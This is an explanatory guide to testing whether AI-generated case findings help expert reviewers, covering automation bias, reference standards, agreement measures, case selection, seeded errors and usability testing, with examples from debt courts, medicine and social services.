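# Testing whether AI-generated case findings help or harm expert reviewers

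## Background: AI findings, reviewers and the question of benefit

Many institutions decide cases by having a qualified person read a file. A court attorney checks a debt claim, a radiologist reads a scan, an asylum caseworker reads an interview. Some of these institutions now also give that person findings, which are statements about the case that an AI system has drawn from the file. The reviewer is the person who examines the case and makes or recommends the decision. Reviewers are usually domain experts, people qualified in the subject of the cases. Only a test can show whether the findings improve their decisions, and the answer differs from tool to tool.

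The Superior Court of Los Angeles County, for example, sends its staff as many as 30,000 requests a year for default judgments, which are rulings without a contest. A company that buys old debts can request one when the person it sues never responds. Worledge, Bensouda Koraichi and colleagues (2026) report in *AI Assistance for Human Review of Default Judgments* that the court's research attorneys spend about four minutes on each request and must verify more than a dozen legal requirements in that time. The average file is about 55 pages long. Defendants respond in only 6% of the court's debt collection cases, so there is rarely anyone else to point out that a debt is too old or an amount is wrong. The researchers audited 188 cases in which the court had granted judgment and found that 4% had defects that should have prevented any judgment.

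The same group built an assistant for these attorneys using a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system that powers chatbots. For each requirement the assistant displays a recommendation ("Satisfied" or "Not Satisfied"), a short explanation and the supporting quotes, which the reviewer can open on the original page. One finding gives the date of the debtor's last payment as December 4, 2022, and cites a sentence on page 2 of the complaint. The reviewer can now open page 2, and look for the sworn evidence that is supposed to back up the date, or she can accept the finding and move on. At four minutes a case she has less than twenty seconds per requirement, so she will not be able to check everything. (The researchers tried the assistant on law students, who had up to ten minutes a case. How court staff would behave under the real time pressure is still unknown.)

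### Kinds of finding

How much work remains for the reviewer depends a good deal on the form of the finding.

A flag marks a place or item that may need attention, such as a suspicious region on a mammogram or a missing document in a court file. Checking a flag takes little effort. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in diagnosis, Sánchez (2026) points out that a clinician can simply inspect the marked region. But the reviewer still has to search everything the tool left unmarked, and this part of the job is easy to neglect.

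A score rates the case with a number, such as a patient's risk of sepsis. It doesn't show the reviewer where to look, and she has to decide what the number should change, often without knowing how reliable it is. Hundreds of US hospitals deployed one such model, the Epic Sepsis Model, before anyone had independently evaluated it. As Sánchez recounts, a later validation on 38,455 hospitalizations found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so none of them could have noticed these error rates.

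A suggested conclusion goes further by proposing the answer itself, such as a diagnosis or "this requirement is satisfied". Checking a diagnosis can take much the same reasoning as reaching one from scratch, and Sánchez hypothesizes that this is why accurate diagnostic advice may do little for physicians. The Los Angeles assistant also suggests conclusions, but it answers narrow questions and attaches the evidence, so checking its conclusions is closer to checking a flag.

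When an AI tool writes the first draft, the reviewer edits it instead of writing one. In *Evaluating Generative AI in Benefits Administration*, Magesh, Martin and colleagues (2026) tested a tool in Colorado that drafts follow-up questions for people claiming unemployment benefits and for their former employers. Some California courts are trying out a tool from the company Learned Hand. Attorneys in Riverside County mainly use it to draft research memos for judges, according to Route Fifty's *California judges are testing a new AI clerk* (2026). Reviewers can fix a bad sentence in a draft fairly easily, but it is harder for them to notice a question that the draft leaves out.

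Summaries raise the same difficulty more sharply, because the reviewer may read the summary instead of the source. The Home Office's *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) describes a British tool that condenses transcripts of asylum interviews. In *Asylum*, a written answer to Parliament, the responsible minister, Norris (2026), called it an aid to casework that caseworkers cannot use to decide a claim. The objection in a legal opinion reported by the immigration law service EIN is that the tool creates new text for the decision-maker to consider, whereas an index would only organize the existing source. Both descriptions can be true, because the caseworker still makes the decision but, if she has read only the summary, cannot take into account anything it left out.

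These differences matter in practice even when the underlying model is good. In an experiment with law students, Nielsen (2025) found that AI highlighting made legal work more efficient, while AI summaries alone did not. Many tools combine several forms. AHRQ, the US federal agency for research on health care quality, describes the overall change in clinical work as a shift from decision-maker to AI reviewer. It warns that this shift relies on the assumption that people will check AI output effectively and consistently.

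### Accuracy, usability and utility

A tool's accuracy, usability and utility are easy to confuse. Accuracy is how well its findings agree with the reference standard, the answers that evaluators treat as correct when they score decisions. A wrong finding contradicts that standard, and a missing finding is one the tool should have reported but did not. Usability is whether reviewers can operate the tool and understand its output without making harmful mistakes. Utility is whether reviewers make better or faster decisions with the tool than without it.

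A tool can have any one of these without the other two. Imagine software whose only job is to warn reviewers when a debt is past California's four-year limit for suing:

- **Accurate only.** The software gets the date right in 95 files out of 100, but it delivers the results in a spreadsheet with its own numbering. Reviewers cannot match the rows to their cases, so they give up and decide as they did before.
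- **Usable only.** The screen is clear and everyone understands it, but the software picks out the date on which the lender wrote off the debt, when the law counts from the last payment. Reviewers learn to look up the date themselves and save no time.
- **Useful only.** Most of the warnings are false, and the layout is so confusing that some reviewers mistake a warning for a final ruling and reject a few valid claims. Yet the warnings send people to payment records that they used to skip, and they catch far more expired claims than they wrongly reject.

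The last combination is probably rare. A more realistic worry is a tool that people like and can operate but that brings no measurable gain. All eight adjudicators in the Colorado trial rated the drafting tool as very or somewhat useful, yet Magesh and colleagues found no significant improvement in the time they took or in the quality of their questionnaires. If the agency had relied on a satisfaction survey, the results would have supported buying the tool.

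User confidence can also mislead when the AI's output has been screened first. In the British pilot, specialists checked all the asylum summaries before caseworkers saw them and removed the 9% that were inaccurate or had missing information, according to a ministerial answer on Parallel Parliament's *Asylum* page. Of the users who worked with the remaining summaries, 23% still said they were not fully confident in them. Because caseworkers saw only summaries that had passed inspection, the pilot could not show whether they would have caught the bad ones.

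### Automation bias and related terms

Automation bias is the tendency to follow an automated system instead of checking other available evidence. In *Automation Bias*, a study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues described it as using automated cues as "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". It leads to two kinds of error. A commission error happens when someone follows a wrong finding without verifying it or despite evidence against it. An omission error happens when someone overlooks a problem because the tool did not report it. In the Los Angeles example, the reviewer makes a commission error if she accepts a wrong payment date that page 2 would have corrected, and an omission error if she fails to notice that a declaration is missing because the assistant did not flag it.

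Skitka's *Automation*, a report to NASA, describes an early experiment that shows both errors. Eighty students performed a simulated flight task in which they watched gauges and followed a map. Half had an automated aid that announced events and told them what to do. Of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction on another six. The students with the aid knew that it was imperfect and that the gauges were always right.

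The students with the aid did better overall, averaging about 89 correct responses against 84 for those without it. But they missed an average of 2.4 of the six unannounced events, while the unaided students, who had to watch the gauges anyway, missed 0.2. They also followed an average of 3.9 of the six wrong instructions, even though they underestimated the aid's accuracy, guessing on average that it was right about 82% of the time when the true figure was 94%. These were undergraduates at an unfamiliar task, so the numbers do not carry over to a judge or a physician, but the experiment shows that an aid can raise the average while making certain errors much more common.

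Writers differ on what counts as automation bias. Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, link automation bias to incorrect advice and use "complacency" for the failure to notice that advice is missing. The older, broader usage of "automation bias" covers both, which is convenient for testing a tool because a good test needs wrong findings as well as missing ones.

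Over-reliance means that a reviewer accepts a wrong finding, or stops searching because the tool reported nothing. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring a correct finding. Appropriate reliance means accepting correct findings and rejecting wrong ones. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, distinguish these behaviors from trust, which is an attitude. A person may distrust a system and still rely on it, as Skitka's students did.

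Automation bias is only one cause of over-reliance. A reviewer who reads page 2 carefully and is misled by the same smudged date as the software has over-relied without any bias. Conversely, a reviewer who accepts every finding unread will appear to rely on the software appropriately as long as the findings happen to be correct.

Anchoring is the tendency to stay too close to a first impression or a first number, whatever its source. A physician who anchors on her own initial diagnosis may dismiss a correct suggestion from the software, which is under-reliance. If she sees the software's suggestion first, anchoring can bias her toward it even while she carefully checks the evidence. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced physicians' accuracy by a similar amount whether they believed it came from an AI system or from a human expert.

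### From cockpits to language models

Research on automation bias began in aviation, where computers had taken over tasks such as calculating fuel-efficient routes and diagnosing malfunctions. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley set out broader terms for what can go wrong with automation. They used "misuse" for relying on it too much and "disuse" for neglecting it, commonly after too many false alarms. They traced many of those false alarms to designers who had ignored how rare the target condition was. The sepsis model, for example, wrongly flagged about 17% of the hospitalizations without sepsis, and because most patients do not have sepsis, those false alarms far outnumbered the correct alerts. They used "abuse" for automating a function without due regard for human performance, which leaves the operator with whatever tasks the machine does not do.

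Lee and See (2004), in *Trust in Automation*, describe how the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. They also describe paper mills where some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined the potential benefits. Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, synthesized the existing experiments and concluded that automation bias affects experts as well as novices and that training or instructions do not prevent it.

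Researchers then documented the same tendency among clinicians using decision support software, and more recently the discussion has moved to AI systems in general. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, argue that this tendency can erode a user's ability to meaningfully control such a system. This matters because a human reviewer is often the promised safeguard. Language models may make the problem worse because fluent prose can convey more confidence than the content deserves. Sánchez considers this plausible but found no study that tested it directly.

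### Why accuracy does not settle the question

It is tempting to reason that if a tool is more accurate than the people who use it, their decisions will improve. A little arithmetic shows why this does not follow. Suppose a reviewer and a tool separately answer the same 100 yes-or-no questions. The reviewer gets 85 right and the tool gets 90. Both are right on 78 questions and both are wrong on 3; on 12 only the tool is right, and on 7 only the reviewer is. They therefore disagree on 19 questions, and the outcome depends on how the reviewer resolves them:

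| What the reviewer does when the tool disagrees | Correct answers out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Accepts only the correct findings | 97 |
| Accepts every finding | 90 |
| Rejects every finding | 85 |
| Accepts only the wrong findings | 78 |

The tool is equally accurate in every row. Real reviewers will fall somewhere in between, though the range is not a strict limit, because a tool can also change how carefully people read. A citation might lead a reviewer to a page that corrects an error she and the tool would otherwise have shared, or a reassuring screen might stop her from reading a page she would have understood.

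A model can score much higher alone than physicians do when they use it. Sánchez reports that in an older trial with GPT-4, a model from 2023, the model alone scored a median of 92% on diagnostic vignettes, while physicians scored 76% with access to it and 74% without.

A proper evaluation therefore compares unaided reviewers, the tool alone, and reviewers assisted by the tool on the same cases. Theரdifference in performance between assisted and unaided reviewers is the benefit or harm. Researchers can use the tool's own score to tell whether reviewers are correcting its errors or discarding its correct findings. When assisted reviewers do better than both unaided reviewers and the tool alone, researchers call this complementary performance.

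Worledge and colleagues report accuracy for unaided law students, the AI assistant alone and students using the assistant. When checking the last payment date and the time limit, unaided students were right 78% of the time, the assistant 87% and assisted students 88%. When checking that the request for judgment did not exceed the original complaint, the figures were 90%, 93% and 91%, so assisted students did barely better than unaided students even though the assistant alone was more accurate than both. With 204 evaluations in each group, gaps of one or two points between the assisted students and the assistant could easily be chance, and the researchers do not claim that assisted students had a statistically significant advantage over the assistant alone.

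## Choosing the test cases and settling the correct answers

Before comparing reviewers with and without a tool, evaluators have to choose the cases and decide which answers count as correct. These choices can make a useless tool look helpful or hide the most damaging errors.

### Start with the decisions

Evaluators should begin with a task analysis, which is a list of the decisions that make up a review. For each decision, the list gives the evidence the reviewer needs, the time she has and the harm that each kind of mistake does. Part of the list for the Los Angeles debt cases might look like this:

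| Decision | Evidence | Harm if she misses a defect | Harm if she sees a defect that isn't there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the debt recent enough to sue over? | Date of last payment, with sworn support | Someone must pay a debt that the law no longer enforces | A company loses a valid claim |
| Does the amount match the complaint? | Complaint and request for judgment | The debtor pays too much | The company recovers too little |
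| Does the complaint give the debtor's last known address? | Complaint, with sworn support | A technical error stands | The company refiles for nothing |

Worledge and colleagues graded defects in a similar way, separating those that should stop a judgment from those that should reduce it or only require an amended complaint. Without such grades, a tool that catches ten wrong addresses would score higher than one that catches nine expired debts.

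Evaluators can also use the list to decide what to show participants. If a decision depends on a sworn declaration, participants need the whole file, not an extract. If they have four minutes per case at work, a test without a time limit will probably exaggerate how much they check.

### When relevance is a matter of judgment

Some questions that look factual turn out to need judgment. *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (Moon, Tamura and colleagues, 2026) describes a study with a large Canadian child welfare agency that was worried about keeping some families in its system for too long. Its caseworkers write each family a plan of concrete activities, such as attending a treatment program, and then record their calls and visits in case notes. The researchers asked Llama 3.1, a small language model from 2024, whether each note showed progress on an activity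 in the plan. They used this model because it could run locally and keep the notes confidential. One researcher also labeled all 6,031 notes from 100 cases by hand, and consulted two colleagues at the agency about the ambiguous ones.

One family's plan said that the agency would get the separated parents to work with a mediator. The parents disagreed so often that the caseworker reluctantly became the go-between who arranged visits with the children. The agency colleagues explained that managers might not count a note about this as progress on the plan, because mediating is not a caseworker's job. But one could also count it as progress, because caseworkers often go beyond their official duties to build rapport with a family.

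In another case, a parent kept canceling visits with a child. The first few cancellations looked harmless, but as they continued, they became a sign that the plan was failing. So the right label for the note about the first cancellation depends on whether the labeler has read the later notes. To test reviewers fairly, evaluators should freeze each file at the date of the decision and judge it by what a reviewer could have known then.

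The model's labels matched the researcher's moderately well on the shortest cases (a kappa of 0.60, explained below) but less well on cases that lasted roughly eight months to a year (0.40). In those longer cases, it marked 47% of the irrelevant notes as relevant. Some of its mistakes were plain misreadings, such as treating general talk of safety as progress on a specific safety plan, or failing to recognize a hospital's acronym. A newer model might well avoid these. But because only one person labeled most of the notes, the study cannot show how often two caseworkers would have agreed, or how much of the model's apparent error came from ambiguity in the question.

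The question itself was also flawed. In the longest cases, new problems such as substance abuse or criminal charges superseded the original plan, so notes about them counted as irrelevant to it. A tool that filtered notes by this definition could label every note correctly and still hide the ones the caseworker most needed to read. Evaluators are more likely to notice such a problem if they go through the task with caseworkers before labeling starts.

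### Building a reference standard

Once the decisions are clear, domain experts should write down the criteria for a correct answer, including how to treat borderline cases. At least two experts then apply the criteria without seeing the tool's findings or each other's answers. An expert who sees the tool's answer first may adopt it, which would make the tool look more accurate than it is.

*OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), a test of AI advice on treating lung cancer, used this kind of blinding. Two oncologists each labeled 50 cases without seeing the AI predictions, the existing labels or the other's assessment. But the developers had reviewed these cases while refining their own system, so they did not count its agreement with the oncologists as independent validation. Evaluators need to test a tool on cases that were not used to improve it.

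Whoever sets the standard should have more time than reviewers get on the job. In the California study, trained law students labeled the cases and spent about 14 minutes on each. When two experts disagree, a third can break the tie, or the two can discuss the case until they agree. Discussion can fix simple oversights, but it can also be inconsistent, so evaluators should keep the original answers and record why anyone changed their mind.

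Having a language model supply the correct answers could save money but calls for caution. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) describes an evaluation of medical advice for children in which AI judges that had to choose between "pass" and "fail" passed 89–100% of the answers that physicians had rated as unsafe.

Even careful experts can all be wrong if they look at the same inadequate evidence. *Reference Standards in Artificial Intelligence Detection of Apical Periodontitis*, a review of software that looks for inflammation at the root of a tooth, warns against taking the correct answer from the same image that the software analyzed. It cites labels that identified only 27% of the teeth found to be diseased by tissue examination (a sensitivity of 0.27). The review also notes that reporting guidelines for such studies require researchers to describe their labels,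 but not to make them independent of the image.

Later outcomes can supply some of that independence. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* (Al-Bazzaz, Janicijevic and Strand, 2024) classified mammograms as cancer or healthy using two years of follow-up, so the answer did not rest only on what someone saw in the image. Outcomes are harder to use where the decision affects what happens next. If an agency removes a child from a home, nobody finds out what would have happened had the child stayed. A bad outcome also does not prove that the decision was unreasonable given what the reviewer knew.

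Past official decisions are easy to obtain but are a poor standard for correct answers. If the Los Angeles researchers had treated the judgments they audited as correct, a tool would have lost points for spotting an expired debt.

Official decisions can also reflect factors unrelated to the merits of a case. *Street-Level AI* (Pokharel, Farabi and colleagues, 2025) examines homelessness services in St. Louis, where caseworkers have scores that rate each household's vulnerability. For families and young people, the scores were barely better than chance at predicting who received intensive housing support. Whether anyone gets housing depends heavily on what is available at the time. Evaluators who used these decisions as the correct answers would partly be testing whether reviewers can guess what housing was available.

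### Measuring agreement with kappa

Evaluators should report how often their experts agreed before any discussion. The raw percentage can be misleading, because two people who rarely mark a defect will agree on most cases by chance. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more agreement than chance would produce. Suppose two experts read 100 cases. Both mark a defect in 10, neither marks one in 80, and they disagree on the other 10, each marking a defect in 5. They agree on 90 cases, so observed agreement is 0.90.

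Each expert marked 15 of the 100 cases. If they had chosen those cases at random, both would mark a given case with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and neither would mark it with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225. The agreement expected by chance is the sum of these, 0.745. Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745), or about 0.61.

By a common convention, values from 0.41 to 0.60 are "moderate" and those from 0.61 to 0.80 are "substantial", so the agreement between these experts is just high enough to count as substantial. That may still not be good enough, because they agreed on only half of the 20 cases in which at least one of them saw a defect.

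Kappa also depends on how common the defects are. If both experts had marked only 2 cases and neither had marked 88, with the same 10 disagreements, agreement would still be 90% but kappa would fall to about 0.23. Evaluators should therefore publish the full counts along with kappa. Even when kappa is high, the experts may be wrong because they share the same mistake.

### When experts disagree for good reasons

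A low kappa can mean that the criteria are vague or that someone was careless, and evaluators can fix both. It can also mean that the cases have no single correct answer. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* contrasts two questions about a medical note. The first is whether the note kept an emergency instruction. This has a definite answer, so the experts should resolve any disagreement about it. The second is whether the note is complete enough, which clinicians can reasonably dispute, so their disagreement is worth keeping.

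A majority vote erases disagreement among experts. *What Does It Mean for a Medical AI System to Be Right?* (2026) discusses an alternative called soft labels, which record how opinion is divided. If three of five experts see a defect, the label is 60% rather than "defect". Evaluators who need a yes-or-no score can accept either answer in disputed cases and report those cases separately. They should not call it over-reliance when a reviewer accepts a finding that a sizable share of the experts would also accept.

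Disagreement among experts also limits what we can conclude from a high score. If experts typically match the majority answer 90% of the time, another equally good expert has about an even chance of scoring above 90%, by the reasoning in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty* (2026). A tool that scores 92% on such a test is therefore not necessarily better than an expert.

An experiment with knee X-rays shows how the choice of standard can change whether a tool appears to help. In *Ground Truth Bias in AI-Assisted Medical Annotation*, Baltay, Ilcsik and Borbély (2026) had 51 high-school students look for signs of osteoarthritis in 50 images, with and without an AI classifier. The researchers had trained the classifier on labels from a public repository. Measured against that repository's labels, the students' accuracy rose from 60.4% without the tool to 65.3% with it, a statistically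 significant gain.

A radiologist and two radiology residents then graded the images again without seeing the old labels or the tool's predictions. They graded 23 of the 50 as doubtful, between healthy and diseased. On the remaining 27, accuracy went from 78.4% to 80.8%, and the main analysis found no significant gain. Much of the apparent benefit came from the doubtful images, where the tool moved students toward the repository's answer.

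The tool may still have been useful, because a real effect is harder to detect with 27 images and a secondary test did find a small improvement. The new panel was also not clearly a better authority, since its members' kappa on the yes-or-no question was only 0.38 (using a version of the measure for three or more raters). But the researchers could have claimed a clear benefit only by trusting the repository on the images that the panel found doubtful.

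The treatment of doubtful cases also changed the kind of over-reliance that appeared. When those images were left out or counted as diseased, every instance of over-reliance was a student accepting the AI's wrong finding that a diseased knee was healthy. When they were counted as healthy, 247 of the 354 instances were students accepting a false alarm. Evaluators should choose a rule for doubtful cases before they see the results, then report whether another reasonable rule would change the conclusion.

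### Natural and enriched case mixes

A natural case mix is a random or consecutive sample of the work that reviewers receive. It is the right choice for estimating how often the tool errs and how much time it saves in a normal week, but it will contain few rare defects. In the California study's sample, every case met the same two of the seven requirements, including the one for a sworn declaration, so the study could not test whether anyone would notice a missing declaration. Cancers are also rare in breast screening. North American programs find about three or four per 1,000 women, according to *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception*.

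Evaluators often enrich the sample by adding more cases that have defects or in which the tool is wrong. Al-Bazzaz and colleagues used equal numbers of cancer and healthy cases. Enrichment gives more information per hour of an expert's time, but some results from an enriched test do not apply to ordinary work.

The share of rejections that are right depends on how many cases are defective, even if reviewers' skill stays the same. Suppose reviewers catch 70% of defective cases and wrongly reject 10% of sound ones. In a test where half of 1,000 cases are defective, they reject 350 defective cases and 50 sound ones, so 88% of their rejections are right. If only 4% of cases are defective, as with the most serious defects in Los Angeles, they reject 28 defective cases and 96 sound ones, and only 23% of their rejections are right. The mix of cases can also make overall accuracy misleading. Of the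 27 clear X-rays in the knee experiment, 21 showed disease, so a student who called every knee diseased would have scored 77.8%, about the same as the unaided students did.

Evaluators can correct for the mix with arithmetic like this only if reviewers behave the same way in both settings, and there is evidence that they do not. *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* describes an experiment in which clinicians missed cancers at 1% prevalence that they found at 50%. The clinicians believed the low-prevalence cases were part of their real job, so the two settings differed in more than prevalence. The researchers argue that motivation cannot explain the result, since people should try harder when they think the patients are real.

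A test enriched with defective cases may put reviewers on alert and make them look better at catching defects than they are at work. If the test is enriched for tool errors, participants who keep catching them will learn to distrust the tool. The safest plan is to use a natural sample to estimate error rates and a separate enriched sample to study how reviewers respond to errors. Evaluators should not tell participants how common defects and tool errors are in the sample, though some will work it out.

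### Real errors and seeded errors

To get wrong findings for the test cases, evaluators can collect mistakes the tool really made or create seeded errors by changing or deleting findings on purpose.

With seeded errors, evaluators can decide how many errors there are and how harmful each one would be. They can also show the same case with a correct finding to some reviewers and a wrong one to others, so that the difficulty of the case does not distort the comparison. But an invented error may not resemble a real one. A real tool tends to fail on hard material, such as a smudged date, where the reviewer may struggle as well. If evaluators change the date in a finding when the original is legible, reviewers will probably catch the error more often than they would catch real errors at work.

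Real errors avoid this problem, but someone has to find them first. One shortcut is to run several AI systems on the same files and pick cases where they disagree. *OpenMTB-Audit* chose 30 of its 50 cases this way. This method finds plenty of difficult cases, but it misses any error that all the systems make. A reasonable compromise is to study the tool's real mistakes and then seed errors of the same types. The child welfare model, for example, failed to recognize a hospital's acronym, an error few people would think to invent.

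The pattern of errors matters as well as the number. In *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*, von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) asked 46 laypeople to diagnose fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever, using advice from two AI models. The researchers selected 30 correct and 30 wrong predictions from each model, so both appeared equally accurate, but one model suggested dengue far too often. When participants' first answer was wrong and the advice was right, they switched to the advice 55% of the time on average with the balanced model and 12% with the model that favoured dengue. Seeded errors that all point in one direction could therefore make reviewers reject a tool they would use sensibly in practice.

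A seeded error in a live case could hurt someone, so evaluators should use closed cases or have another person check the case before any decision takes effect.

### How many wrong findings a test needs

A test with many cases can still contain too few wrong findings to show how reviewers handle them. If a tool is wrong in 8% of cases, a sample of 100 will contain about 8 wrong findings. If reviewers accept 4 of those, the observed acceptance rate is 50%, but the exact 95% confidence interval (the range of true rates reasonably compatible with that result) runs from about 16% to 84%. That range is too wide to tell whether reviewers accept the tool's wrong findings occasionally or most of the time.

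| Wrong findings | Accepted | 95% interval for the acceptance rate | Natural cases needed if the tool errs in 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 4 | 16% to 84% | 100 |
| 40 | 20 | 34% to 66% | 500 |
| 100 | 50 | 40% to 60% | 1,250 |

A reassuring result from a small test is weak evidence. If reviewers reject all 8 wrong findings, the true rate at which they accept wrong findings could still be as high as 37%. Evaluators need a larger test if they want separate rates for false alarms and missing findings, or for serious and trivial errors, because each group needs enough errors of its own.

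These intervals assume that the decisions are independent. Twenty reviewers who each judge the same two wrong findings also produce 40 decisions, but all 40 concern just two mistakes.

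## Testing usability with domain experts

Once evaluators have test cases and a reference standard, they should check whether reviewers can use the tool before running any large comparison of assisted and unaided reviewers. Suppose a reviewer rejects a wrong payment date, but the software keeps it because she didn't press "Save". A comparison would count this as over-reliance, even though she caught the error.

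Makers of medical devices have a well-developed procedure for such tests, and courts and agencies can borrow most of it. *Applying Human Factors and Usability Engineering to Medical Devices* (2016), guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describes two stages. In formative tests, makers look for problems while the design can still change. In a final validation, they check that the intended users can operate the finished product without serious errors. The FDA revised the guidance in August 2026, but *FDA Updates Landmark Human Factors Guidance for Medical Devices* (2026), by the consultancy Emergo by UL, reports that the core expectations are the same.

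### Observing the current work

Evaluators should begin by watching how reviewers work now. In the Los Angeles court, an observer could sit beside a research attorney during several debt cases, note which documents she opens and when she stops looking, and then ask her why. She might say that she always checks the payment date in the complaint against an account statement at the back of the file, because complaints often get it wrong. This check may not appear in any written procedure, and an assistant that cites only the complaint could lead her to skip it.

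Past failures are also worth studying. *Usability of a Patch-Type Ultrasound System for Non-Invasive Hemodynamic Monitoring* describes a test with anesthesiologists that drew on three years of reported problems with similar devices. A court could study judgments it later had to set aside, and a benefits agency could study decisions that claimants overturned on appeal.

The next step is a use-related risk analysis, which extends the earlier list of decisions to cover the ways people might misuse the screen. Fiala and Maiorana (2026), in *Content of Human Factors Information in Medical Device Marketing Submissions, Final Guidance*, present FDA's template for it. A simplified version for the debt assistant might look like this:

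| Task | Possible use error | Harm | Critical? | Protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Check the last payment date | Accepts the date without opening the source | Someone must pay an expired debt | Yes | The source sentence appears beside the date |
| Check that the tool read every page | Takes "no defects found" to cover a blank scan | A defect on that page goes unseen | Yes | The tool gives no result for requirements that may depend on the page |
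| Confirm the debtor's address | Overlooks a formatting warning | The company files a correction | No | A reminder before closing the case |

A use error is an action, or a failure to act, that leads to a result the user or manufacturer did not expect. The term avoids blaming the user, since poor design is often the cause. A critical task is one that could cause serious harm if the user does it wrongly or skips it. FDA advises manufacturers to weigh the severity of the harm more heavily than its probability, because nobody can say how often users will make an error until someone has watched them use the device.

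### Tasks for a session

Most demonstrations of AI tools show a correct finding and a reviewer who accepts it. A usability session needs to cover what happens when things go wrong. Five tasks belong in every session:

| Task | Example from a debt case | What the observer looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Trace a finding to its source | The tool cites page 2 for the payment date | Does she reach the right sentence, and notice if it doesn't support the finding? |
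| Reject a wrong finding | The tool marks an expired debt "Satisfied" | Does her correction reach the final record? |
| Add a finding the tool missed | The file has no sworn declaration, and the tool is silent | Is there anywhere to enter the defect? |
| Notice an unreadable or absent document | Page 31 is a black rectangle | Does she understand that the tool could not read it? |
| Recover from a mistaken acceptance | After she accepts the date, a later page contradicts it | Can she reverse her decision, and does the draft order change too? |

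A participant who fails to correct a wrong finding may not have noticed the error or may not have known how to correct it. Evaluators can distinguish between these two explanations by presenting some errors without warning and pointing out others and asking participants to fix them. The unannounced errors should come first, because participants who have just corrected one mistake will look for more.

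Some kinds of understanding don't show up in a person's actions, so after the tasks the evaluator can ask an open question, such as "What does it mean when this box is empty?" Some participants may think an empty box means the tool found no problem, when it means the tool did not check.

### Early tests with simulated findings

Designers can test a first prototype without a working AI model by writing the findings themselves and showing them in a clickable mock-up or on paper. They can also run a "Wizard of Oz" test, in which a colleague in another room plays the part of the AI and sends findings while the reviewer works. Like seeded errors, simulated findings may not resemble what a model produces, so a later round should use real output, including its odd phrasing and broken citations.

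In these early sessions, participants can think aloud, saying what they are looking at, what they expect and what puzzles them. Suppose the screen shows a green tick next to "Declaration", and a reviewer says, "Good, so that's sworn." The tick means only that the file contains a declaration. An observer who recorded only her clicks would miss this misunderstanding. The person running the session should ask neutral questions such as "What are you thinking now?", because asking "Did you see the warning?" reveals that there is one. *Exploring Usability of a Clinical Decision Support System for Cancer Care* describes a plan for such sessions, in which participants comment on the interface as they work through realistic scenarios. The designers prepared 52 activities.

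Thinking aloud may also change what people do. A reviewer who has to explain why she accepts a finding may examine the evidence more carefully than she otherwise would. The FDA therefore allows thinking aloud in formative tests but not in the final validation.

### Finding the cause of an error

Observers should record every use error, along with "close calls" in which a participant has difficulty but recovers before doing harm. They should also note repeated attempts and visible confusion. After the participant has finished all the scenarios, the interviewer asks about each problem, including what happened and how.

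In a hypothetical example from FDA, three participants start to purge an infusion line before disconnecting it from the patient. The observers can't tell why, but in interviews all three say the purge options on the screen confused them. Two participants who made no error mention the same problem. The manufacturer redesigns the screen, and nobody makes the error in the next test.

Interviews cannot replace observation, because people often don't notice their own mistakes. People can also make the same error for different reasons. For example, three attorneys might accept the same wrong payment date. One might not realize that the citation is a link. Another might open the page but mistake the date the lender sold the debt for the payment date. The third might know how to check but feel that she has no time. Designers can help the first attorney by making the link more obvious and the second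 by highlighting the right sentence. The third attorney's problem may be her workload, which changing the link won't fix.

FDA would have designers revising the tool first try to remove the opportunity for error, then add safeguards, and rely on warnings or training last, since people forget what they learn in training. For the blank scan, the best remedy is for the software to withhold "Satisfied" whenever the evidence might be on a page it could not read. A pop-up warning would be less effective, and a line in the manual would be the least effective of the three.

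Every fix needs another test because it can cause new problems. If the tool warns about every slightly blurred page, reviewers will soon dismiss the warnings. The FDA gives the example of a user who ignores a real overheating alarm because the device has given so many false ones.

### The final validation

The interface, instructions and training should be in their final form before the validation begins. Evaluators decide in advance what counts as success on each task. Participants then work alone through complete cases that include every critical task, under conditions close to their actual working conditions.

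The FDA tells manufacturers not to time tasks unless speed matters clinically. Courts, however, should impose the usual time limit and present cases one after another, because reviewers with extra time may check more than they would at work.

Participants should get the same training that staff will get, then have time to forget some of it before the test. FDA considers an hour's break enough in some cases and recommends a day or more in others. *Usability Evaluation of a Central Monitoring System with AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction* describes a test in which 22 intensive care nurses had 15 minutes of training and began the tasks 10 minutes later. That gap is too short to show how well nurses would remember the meaning of the prediction score a month later.

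If participants still make serious errors that a better design could prevent, the designers have to revise the tool and retest the changed parts. FDA does not accept a promise to fix the problem in the next version, or to provide more training, unless the manufacturer can show that the training works.

### How many participants

A short formula gives the chance that a test will reveal a problem. Suppose each participant has a probability p of running into it. The chance that one participant avoids it is 1 − p, and the chance that all n participants avoid it is (1 − p)^n. The chance of seeing the problem at least once is therefore:

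1 − (1 − p)^n

| Chance per participant (p) | Participants (n) | Calculation | Chance of seeing the problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.31 | 5 | 1 − 0.69^5 | 84% |
| 0.10 | 5 | 1 − 0.90^5 | 41% |
| 0.10 | 15 | 1 − 0.90^15 | 79% |

The first row is the basis of the popular advice that five users are enough. A p of 0.31 is a common assumption for ordinary software, but a test with five people will probably miss a problem that affects one reviewer in ten. Even with 15 people, the chance of missing it is about one in five.

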